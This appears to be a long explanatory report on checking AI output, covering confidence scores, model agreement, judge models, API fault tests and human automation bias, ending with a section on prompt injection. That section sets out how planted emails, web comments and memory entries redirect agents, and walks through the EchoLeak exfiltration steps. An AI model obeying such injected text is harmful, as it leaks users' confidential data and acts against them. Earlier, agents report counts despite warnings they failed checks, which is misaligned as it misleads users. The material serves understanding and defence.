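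The models' own confidence did little to separate right values from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74. The researchers also asked each model five times and measured how often it gave the same value, but this worked no better. Repetition exposes random errors, but a model that consistently misreads a page gives the same wrong value every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem on a test of graduate-level science questions. In one set of results, answers were highly consistent on 77% of entries and wrong on 48% of those entries.

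Jin and colleagues replaced the model's stated confidence with 34 measurements of each value it extracted from a document. Some concern legibility, such as whether separate text-recognition software reads the same characters. Others compare the value's position with where that field appeared on similar past documents, or record whether a second model gives the same value. A statistical model trained on documents with known answers combines the measurements into one probability that the value is correct. In one case, a model gave the time of printing as a document's issue date with a stated confidence of 94%, but the combined score was 8%.

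To set the threshold, the company first chooses the highest error rate it will accept among approved fields. It then uses a separate set of labelled documents to find a threshold that keeps the error rate below that limit, with a margin for chance variation. The table shows the results for the real invoices. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Highest accepted error rate | Fields approved on the model's own confidence | Fields approved on the combined score | Maximum errors approved per 1,000 fields, combined score |
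|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 28.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 0.1% to 1.6% | 49.4% | 49 |
| 20% | 0.6% to 12.2% | 66.5% | 133 |

Raising the target from 5% to 20% more than doubles the share of fields that skip human review, but it allows over nine times as many errors. Even the 5% target lets one in 20 approved fields be wrong, which is a lot for bank details or amounts. The arithmetic and format rules contributed little to the combined score. Most wrong values had a valid format. Check digits would have exposed many misread digits, but the documents had no account numbers that included them.

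The limit on errors also depends on new documents resembling the ones used to set the threshold. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) tested their software on documents that didn't. The software scores the extracted value and its reported location on the page separately, because either can be wrong while the other is right. The value score had an AUROC of 0.940 on familiar kinds of document, but only 0.611 and 0.783 on two unfamiliar kinds of form. The location score also did worse on the new forms. Labelling about 120 fields from each kind raised its AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on one and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. A company therefore needs to label some examples of each new kind of document before it relies on an old threshold.

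### When several models agree

Another common check is to give the same document to several models and have a person review only their disagreements. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, tested this on 15,600 annual reports that US companies filed between 2000 and 2025. Four open-weight models were given the same selected passages and instructions, and looked for numerical limits in the companies' loan terms, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings.

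Agreement can't reveal an error that all the models make. Each model's answer consists of the true value, any error the models share, and any error of its own. Subtracting one answer from another gives

Comparing two outputs, A and B, can reveal errors that differ between them, but not an error they share. Subtracting one from the other cancels both the truth and the shared error: (truth + shared error + A's own error) − (truth + shared error + B's own error) = A's own error − B's own error.

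Comparing models' answers can't reveal an error they all share, because subtracting one answer from another cancels both the truth and the shared error. If a faulty PDF converter drops a zero from the lamp invoice, every model receives 4,800 instead of 48,000. Their answers match exactly, and all are wrong by 43,200.

Gun showed the effect by changing one rule, whether to count limits in loan contracts attached to a report as well as those in the report itself. Counting the contracts raised the share of reports with a limit by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, and it cut the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s from about 13 percentage points to less than 8. But disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so the agreement rate barely reflected either change.

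To estimate how often the models were wrong together, Gun had newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the filings in full. When all four original models found a limit, they were right in 138 of 140 sampled filings. When all four found none, an estimated 5.2% of the filings contained one (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%). The four models therefore all missed about one in eight of the filings that stated a limit. A company that reviewed only the 11% of filings on which the models disagreed would not have checked any of the filings that all four missed.

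The 5.2% falls to about 1% if limits include only conditions that the borrower must meet at every testing date. The full-text readers were also language models and could share errors of their own. As a small check, Gun labelled 30 clear-cut clauses without seeing the readers' answers, agreed with them on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four.

Gun traced all 16 of the missed limits in the main sample to rules that the four models shared:

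- In eight cases, the instructions had not asked for that kind of limit.
- In five, the software had not selected the passage, so no model received it.
- In two, the contract gave the limit as a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break. The quote-matching software couldn't find the models' quotes in the text, so it deleted all four answers.

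In the last case, a check meant to stop fabrication caused an omission.

Models also share errors when common software isn't the cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike.

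Agreement between models is still useful as one signal among several. If two models give different values for the same field, at least one is wrong. In the invoice test by Jin and colleagues, using two models raised the share of fields approved at the 10% target from about 41% to 49%.

### Models as reviewers

A judge model can compare the output with the source and look for any kind of problem, but it is weak at catching omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked clinical notes against transcripts, then made 500 flawed copies of the notes. They removed a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, from 298 copies and added or changed something in the other 202.

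The researchers then compared eight judge setups that differed in instructions, scoring scale and the number of times the judge was asked. The judges scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when the researchers had added or changed something. When the researchers had removed a fact, the judges did so in only 50% to 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

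In practice, a judge doesn't have a complete copy of the note for comparison. Without one, the design that was best at comparing pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other designs flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

A likely reason is that the judge can look up a false statement in the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to look up. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript instead and then check whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both are clear improvements, but even the better version missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both versions also failed when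 the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding was missing from the examination section but still appeared in the diagnosis.

Other judges might do better, since the main tests used one family of models without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic. A judge from Google's Gemini family caught about 20% of omissions in one design, with false alarms below 4%. The researchers' company, Composo, uses a judge in its own product that also did badly on omissions, which makes the finding more credible. The same team found in its review of AI scribes that what a judge flags also depends heavily on how strict its instructions are.

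Judges also had trouble with financial documents. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, most of them in Chinese. In one report, for example, the text gave growth as 10.9% while the table showed 5.7%. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for human reviewers. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning across a document, but only 28% of its flags for such errors were right. The best score for any model was about 60% on short industry reports and below 15% on long share and bond prospectuses.

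He and colleagues ran these tests in May 2025, so the scores are not a guide to current models. In the same test, reasoning raised one small model's overall score from 17.4% to 40.0%, and reasoning is now common.

### Testing the system that supplied the data

Comparing an answer with its source doesn't help if the source is wrong. Programs usually fetch data through an application programming interface, or API. Dip and colleagues sent slightly faulty requests to 15 public research APIs. The requests used a plausible but wrong filter name, had a typo in a filter's value, or asked for more records per page than the service allows. Eleven of the 15 APIs responded to at least one kind of mistake with a success code and wrong or incomplete data.

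When a query misnamed a filter, ten of the databases ignored the filter and counted every record. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number.

The researchers then built a catalogue of 400 biological samples with faults they could switch on. Agents running on seven open-weight models had to count the samples that met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a total, so an agent couldn't spot a fault by reading the records.

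The harness can test such a total without knowing the right answer. Suppose the catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 70 passed quality control, and the agent asks for the number that passed. The harness sends two more queries, one for tumour samples that did not pass and one for all tumour samples. If the filter works, the counts add up:

70 + 50 = 120.

If the API ignores the quality filter, all three queries return 120, and

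120 + 120 ≠ 120.

Dip and colleagues call this rule the count identity. The harness applies it to every condition in the request, and a count that fails is retried once. In SilentGuard, the researchers' full system, the harness removes any count that fails again, and the agent can report only counts that passed. The table shows the results of runs with a fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
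|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Passed on a judge's opinion, formed without the extra queries | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed the test | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warned the agent and allowed it to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Blocked counts that a judge rejected after seeing the extra queries | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| Withheld counts that failed the test (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

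The agents reacted to the warnings but usually gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. This is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training rewards guessing.

Permission to abstain helped only when combined with the test. A general instruction to be careful and abstain when unsure left 73.3% of answers wrong. Even with both the warning and the permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, that share was below 4% for every model.

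Larger commercial models had the same problem. Without a guard, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs. SilentGuard reduced this to 1.4% or less.

#### What the test costs and what it misses

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. In faulty runs, the user got no count 95.8% of the time. The overall effect depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, unguarded agents answer 90% of tasks and 24.6% of those answers are wrong, while guarded agents answer 67% and 3.3% of those are wrong. Per 100 tasks, that is roughly 68 correct and 22 wrong answers without the guard, and 64 correct and 2 wrong with it, so most of the lost answers were wrong.

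The count identity can't detect a fault that affects every query in the same way. Suppose another 15 tumour samples are marked "pass with warning" and the API counts them as "pass". It returns 85 samples that passed and 35 that did not. These add up to 120, so the harness releases 85 although the right count is 70.

Dip and colleagues measured this weakness with six kinds of fault that they wrote after finishing the system. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and the rest all came from faults that left the sums intact. The test can also raise false alarms. If records with no quality result appear in neither group, the counts won't add up even though the API is working.

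When the harness also recalculated failed counts by another route, it produced more correct answers on the new faults, but 49 of its repairs were wrong and labelled as verified.

On nine real APIs, agents given slightly wrong documentation gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time without a guard and 21.3% of the time with SilentGuard. Checking each request against the API's published list of parameters is much simpler and alone gave a rate of 21.0%, so the count identity was not responsible for the improvement.

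### Can layered checks bring hallucination to zero?

Răduță and colleagues argue that a system can achieve "zero hallucination" even though a model can't. They work for FlowX.AI, which makes software for building AI agents. Their design has six layers: retrieval from approved documents, fixed workflows, several kinds of verification, abstention, complete logs and continuous monitoring.

The argument relies on multiplying the layers' miss rates. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when the misses are independent, but 20% do when both checks miss the same errors. The paper assumes that different kinds of checks have different weaknesses, which is reasonable for some combinations, such as a judge model and an arithmetic rule. A company would have to measure how often its checks miss the same errors, since in Gun's results four different models and a quote check all failed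 because of rules they shared.

The paper's evidence doesn't show a hallucination rate near zero. Its main example, an insurer that extracts data from claims, is hypothetical, but still has a hallucination rate of 8% after the system repairs itself. The real test covers only two of the six layers, in a simplified version of the company's software. The judge models had AUROCs of about 0.84, much better than the 0.640 for matching, and averaging the two scores was slightly worse than using the judge alone. Withholding the half of the answers with the weakest matches raised the share without hallucinations from 65.1% to 76.0%, so almost a quarter of the answers users would receive still contained a hallucination.

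Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that some errors would still escape and that their test doesn't establish a rate for the full system, so their title is stronger than the claims in their text. The design would also pass an agent that accurately reports a wrong count from a faulty API, because it checks answers against their sources.

Letting no errors through is more realistic for a narrow class of errors that an exact test can detect. In the trial with new faults, SilentGuard released no wrong counts when its test raised an alarm. It also withheld every correct count that set off the alarm, including all 27 such counts in one group of 36 tasks.

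## Do human reviewers catch what the checks miss?

Organisations usually rely on a professional to read and sign whatever a model produces. Reviewers catch many errors but miss a substantial share. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians who had answered a question correctly gave up the right answer about a third of the time when the model's answer was wrong. They still did better overall with the model than without it, because it corrected more of their mistakes than it caused.

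### What the rules assume

The New York courts' policy on AI in court filings, which took effect in June 2026, includes a model rule that judges can adopt. The rule requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI, including people without a lawyer, to "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes. Their signature certifies the review, and the court can sanction them if they didn't do it properly.

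Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that the New York rules and guidance treat careful human review as sufficient protection. But there is no body of evidence on how often lawyers catch errors in AI-written legal work. Existing studies, such as the test of Lexis and Westlaw, measure how often the tools themselves fail.

Evidence from finance and software is also thin; most of the recent controlled experiments involve physicians. In He and colleagues' test, even people looking for planted errors in financial documents missed some or raised false alarms. For software, *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

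### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

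The physicians with altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably never saw an error. The scores don't measure the share of errors caught. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

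An older experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level.

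Some published rates of automation bias look much lower, partly because the totals include cases in which the advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix 29 mistakes. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

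*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those 5,264, so pathologists harmfully adopted about one in ten of its errors. Neither pathology study tested a language model.

### Better on average, with errors still getting through

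Chanda and colleagues' study measured both the help and the harm from showing physicians a retrieval system's answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. The wrong answers were the system's own, not errors planted by the researchers. The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that is no longer current.

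Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. How they responded to the system's advice depended strongly on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
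| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations therefore made physicians more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was good or bad. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the system's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support. Still, the result is a reason to worry about misgrounding, because a real source that only seems to support a claim may reassure the person checking it.

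The study's figures also show how review can fail while average accuracy improves. Suppose the model is right with probability *a*, independently of the physicians. The physicians were wrong 29.2% of the time on their own and adopted right advice in 64.3% of those cases when it was available. They were right 70.8% of the time and gave in to wrong advice in 35.4% of the cases where they received it. The gains and losses are equal when

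0.292 × *a* × 0.643 = 0.708 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.57. On these assumptions, a model that is right more than 57% of the time raises average accuracy, even though physicians still accept over a third of the errors they could have avoided.

Other trials also found benefits, though not consistently. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had access to it apparently made little use of its good advice.

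*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which software could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence that physicians didn't routinely copy from the chatbot, but the comparison wouldn't reveal an occasional error that a physician accepted.

### What clinicians report and change

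Checking a draft differs from diagnosing with advice, and the evidence on it comes mostly from clinicians' own reports. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of those 141, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected 10% or less. Most considered the errors no worse than moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical.

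The survey can't show how many errors the GPs missed, because they could only report those they noticed. A GP who skims the notes may report fewer errors than one who reads them closely. "Corrected" could also include changes of style, which may be why so many GPs corrected nearly everything. Blease and colleagues didn't check the answers against any notes or recordings, and they warn that early adopters may be unusually positive about the technology.

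Voluntary feedback misses even more. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 visits in which 470 physicians at a large US hospital system used an AI scribe. Only 55 of the physicians left written comments, which covered 467 visits (0.93%), and one physician wrote 151 of them. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 concerned medication, such as a wrong dose. The other 415 physicians may have corrected errors without reporting them, or not seen them. When physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study rated individual drafts, they found problems in about a third.

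In Taylor and colleagues' editing records for 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, partly because some specialties edited much more than others. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no edits. An unedited note may be correct, so neither the 14.9% nor the 21.1% measures the share of errors missed.

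A small audit came closer to measuring that share. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in.

Reviewers do fairly well when finding errors is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists logged an average of 2.7 errors per report when three or four had been planted, and 4.2 when five to seven had been. They logged only three errors in total across 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. The averages only approximate detection rates, because a logged error may not be one of the planted ones.

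### Why reviewers miss errors

There are three common explanations, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

Omissions may be hard for people to catch for the same reason given for judge models, which is that they leave nothing to check. Williams argues that the only way to find a controlling case missing from a brief is to redo the research. This is a strong argument, but measurements of human reviewers don't clearly support it. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors, and conclude that the difficulty may be particular to judge models. In the emergency-department audit, 58% of the notes that physicians wrote without AI also lacked the items that the AI drafts had omitted, which may mean that the items were unimportant.

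**Rare errors may lower vigilance.** A reviewer who reads 99 sound documents for every faulty one has little reason to expect an error in the next. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that explains automation bias by how people allocate their attention. On this account, people stop watching a system that is usually right. The trials described here didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, so for language models this remains an inference. Three of the six recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong, a much higher rate than in most real work, so reviewers could be less alert in practice than in the trial.

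**Fluent text removes warning signs.** Reviewers look again at a hesitant sentence or a garbled figure, but language models usually write errors as smoothly as facts. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation for missed errors plausible but says the studies it reviewed didn't test it directly. The closest measurement is Chanda and colleagues' finding on citations, which concerns apparent support rather than fluency.

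### Ways to organise the review

**Reading everything** gives a reviewer the chance to catch any error. Wu noticed most of the silent failures in his own system by reading its output. The review *For the record*, which covers research on AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in notes by language models may be harder to notice than misheard words, which often make a sentence absurd.

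Reading everything also takes time. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft, according to the same review. Among frequent users in Harvey and colleagues' study, time spent on notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, so another minute and a half of checking would cancel the saving. Some drafts add reading without saving writing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that a New York health system drafted replies to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts.

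**Sampling** costs less but is better for estimating an error rate than for catching errors. Someone who reads a random tenth of the documents will catch about a tenth of the errors at best. If 1% of documents contain an error, a reviewer needs a sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula as for the legal answers. A reviewer who notices only half of the errors needs about 600 documents for a 95% chance of finding one.

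Sending only uncertain items to human reviewers focuses their attention where it is most useful. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), extra model checks reduced the number of radiology reports needing human review from 192 to 88 per 1,000, with no reported loss in error detection. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) found that 76% of an AI system's field checks needed no human review, but those were the checks that turned out to be right or obviously wrong, which a reviewer wouldn't know beforehand. This design also misses errors that receive a high confidence score.

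Confidence signals can help even when a person sees every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two signals helped.

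**Checking the source first** lets the reviewer form a view before reading the model's output. This should help with omissions, because the reviewer already knows what the output should contain. It doesn't remove automation bias, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered first and still gave up many correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources, but the trial didn't measure error detection.

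Software can also point reviewers to the missing facts. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians checked summaries against their sources, with or without flags for possible omissions and hallucinations. All three found more true omissions themselves when they had the flags. They independently highlighted only 52.2% of the omissions the software flagged, so they weren't simply accepting its suggestions. This evidence is preliminary because the study had only three clinicians.

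A second reader, human or model, can catch what the first one missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a literature review in which both human screeners missed a relevant study and both models found it.

Two reviewers also notice different things. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed ten possible omissions in each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.84. A single clinician therefore confirmed 4.24 on average, and adding the second raised the total by about a third. Some of the extra items may be differences of opinion rather than errors the first clinician missed.

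## How can a document or web page give orders to the tool that reads it?

A language model receives its instructions and the text it reads as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. Anyone who can add text to that sequence can try to change what the model does. Researchers have used this weakness to extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot and several AI browsers. The attempts that Google and Microsoft found in actual use in early 2026 were much simpler, and many were a form of advertising.

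### Why a model can't reliably separate orders from data

The developer of the furniture retailer's system can label the lamp invoice with words like "the supplier's document starts here", but the label is only more text in the same context window. Training a model to prioritize its developer's instructions makes a malicious instruction in a document less likely to work, but it can still work.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose the retailer's website has a box for looking up an order, and the program builds its command by pasting in whatever the customer types. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

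Programmers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the customer's text separately. The database treats anything in the slot as a value to look up, so the text can't become part of the command.

David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. A model has no equivalent of the slot. Filtering is also harder, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

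Unlike an order number, a document is also something the model has to interpret. To summarise a contract, it must process sentences that give instructions, and sometimes the user wants it to follow instructions in a document. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to do whatever the finance director's latest email requests. Whether the request is legitimate then depends on who wrote the email, which the model can't establish from the wording alone.

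David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. The criminal who altered the lamp invoice can't edit the retailer's supplier records, but the agent can. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage. This judgement is about how current models work and doesn't rule out a future design that could enforce a boundary.

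### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is often the user, who may want the model to produce something its developer prohibits. Many people call this jailbreaking. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, a term Willison coined for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as chatbots saying embarrassing things.

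In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, and the model acts with the victim's access.

Some attacks make an outsider's text look like the user's message. For example, a link can open an AI assistant with a request already filled in, which the assistant receives as if the user had typed it. A defence that treats documents as untrusted but the user's messages as trusted would miss this attack.

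### Where an outsider's text gets in

| Entry point | How the text gets there |
|---|---|
| Web pages | The outsider runs the site, buys an advert on it or posts a comment |
| Emails and calendar entries | The outsider sends a message or an invitation |
| Shared files | A supplier, customer or job applicant supplies a document |
| Retrieval collections | The organisation's software indexes outside emails and files along with its own |
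| Tool results | A search or database query returns text that an outsider wrote |
| Stored memory | The assistant saves an outsider's instruction and reuses it in later conversations |

An attacker can plant instructions on a website without controlling it. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) redirected four web agents by placing instructions in the kinds of comments, reviews and adverts that appear on legitimate sites. Some agents work from screenshots, so the instructions can also be text in an image.

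**Retrieval** allows planted text to affect the model some time after it arrives. A hostile email has no effect while it sits in a mailbox, but once the search software has indexed it, any later question on a similar subject can bring it into the context window, perhaps next to confidential documents on that subject. The attacker doesn't need to know who will ask or when, and the person who asks may never have opened the email.

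**Browsing** can also give an agent access to the user's logged-in sessions. After someone logs in to a bank, the browser keeps a token that identifies later requests as theirs, so an agent in the same browser can make requests as that user. An agent's access depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues explain that an agent installed as an extension in the user's own browser can use the active sessions. One that opens a fresh browser on the user's computer starts logged out but can still reach local files. One that runs on a remote machine starts logged out and without access to those files, although some services let the user log in there and save the login for next time.

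An agent's memory can make an attack last. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to their memory, and warns that a single hostile entry can influence behaviour for a long time. An agent may also save an instruction that it didn't follow when it first read it. According to the University of Washington's account of its research on AI browsers, some agents mixed information from different websites in memory, probably while compressing it. An agent can then lose the record of where an instruction came from, and so lose the reason to distrust it.

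### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that can read the inbox meets the first two conditions, because the inbox holds both confidential messages and messages from strangers. The third, a way to send information out, is easier to meet than it sounds. A web address can contain data as well as a location, so a tool can send information to whoever runs a site just by loading a picture from it.

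A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector that let AI agents use GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An agent using it could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can write. The agent could also publish proposed changes, where an attacker could collect what it had read.

Other harms need fewer conditions. All of them need untrusted content, but they differ in what else the attacker requires.

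| Harm | What the attacker needs besides untrusted content |
|---|---|
| Theft of confidential data | Access to the data and a way to send it out |
| False summary | Nothing more |
| Biased advice in later conversations | A memory that the assistant can write to |
| Payment to the wrong account | A tool that can change bank details or make payments |
| Deleted files | A tool that can delete files or run commands |

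The retailer could therefore block every outgoing message except payment instructions and still pay the criminal. According to Willison, vendors have usually responded to demonstrations of data theft by blocking the route through which the data left. That protects the data, but the model may still follow the injected instruction and give the user a false summary.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and the files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could cause Copilot to leak some of this material. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which in outline went like this:

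1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like normal business correspondence.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The search finds the email and adds it to the context window with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer contacts the address automatically, which delivers the details to the attacker.

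Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, software that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which sites the display could contact. The researchers got around all three. During the theft, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The victim only has to use Copilot as usual, so training staff to avoid suspicious links wouldn't have helped.

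Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the attack's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5.

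Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a commercial product, but the known attacks were the researchers' own. Reddy and Gujral also go too far in describing earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated similar data theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM.

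Other products have the same combination of access and exposure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network and machines might not have noticed.

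Copilot had another serious flaw a year after EchoLeak, as closing one route for data to leave had not removed the others. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes how one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details and company files. The attack combined a request hidden in the link with two conventional web bugs. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing protection was unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web.

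### AI browsers in 2026

The *same-origin policy*, introduced in 1995, stops a malicious page in one browser tab from reading the bank account open in another. An AI agent that reads both pages and can type into either can weaken this protection, because it can carry information between them as a person could.

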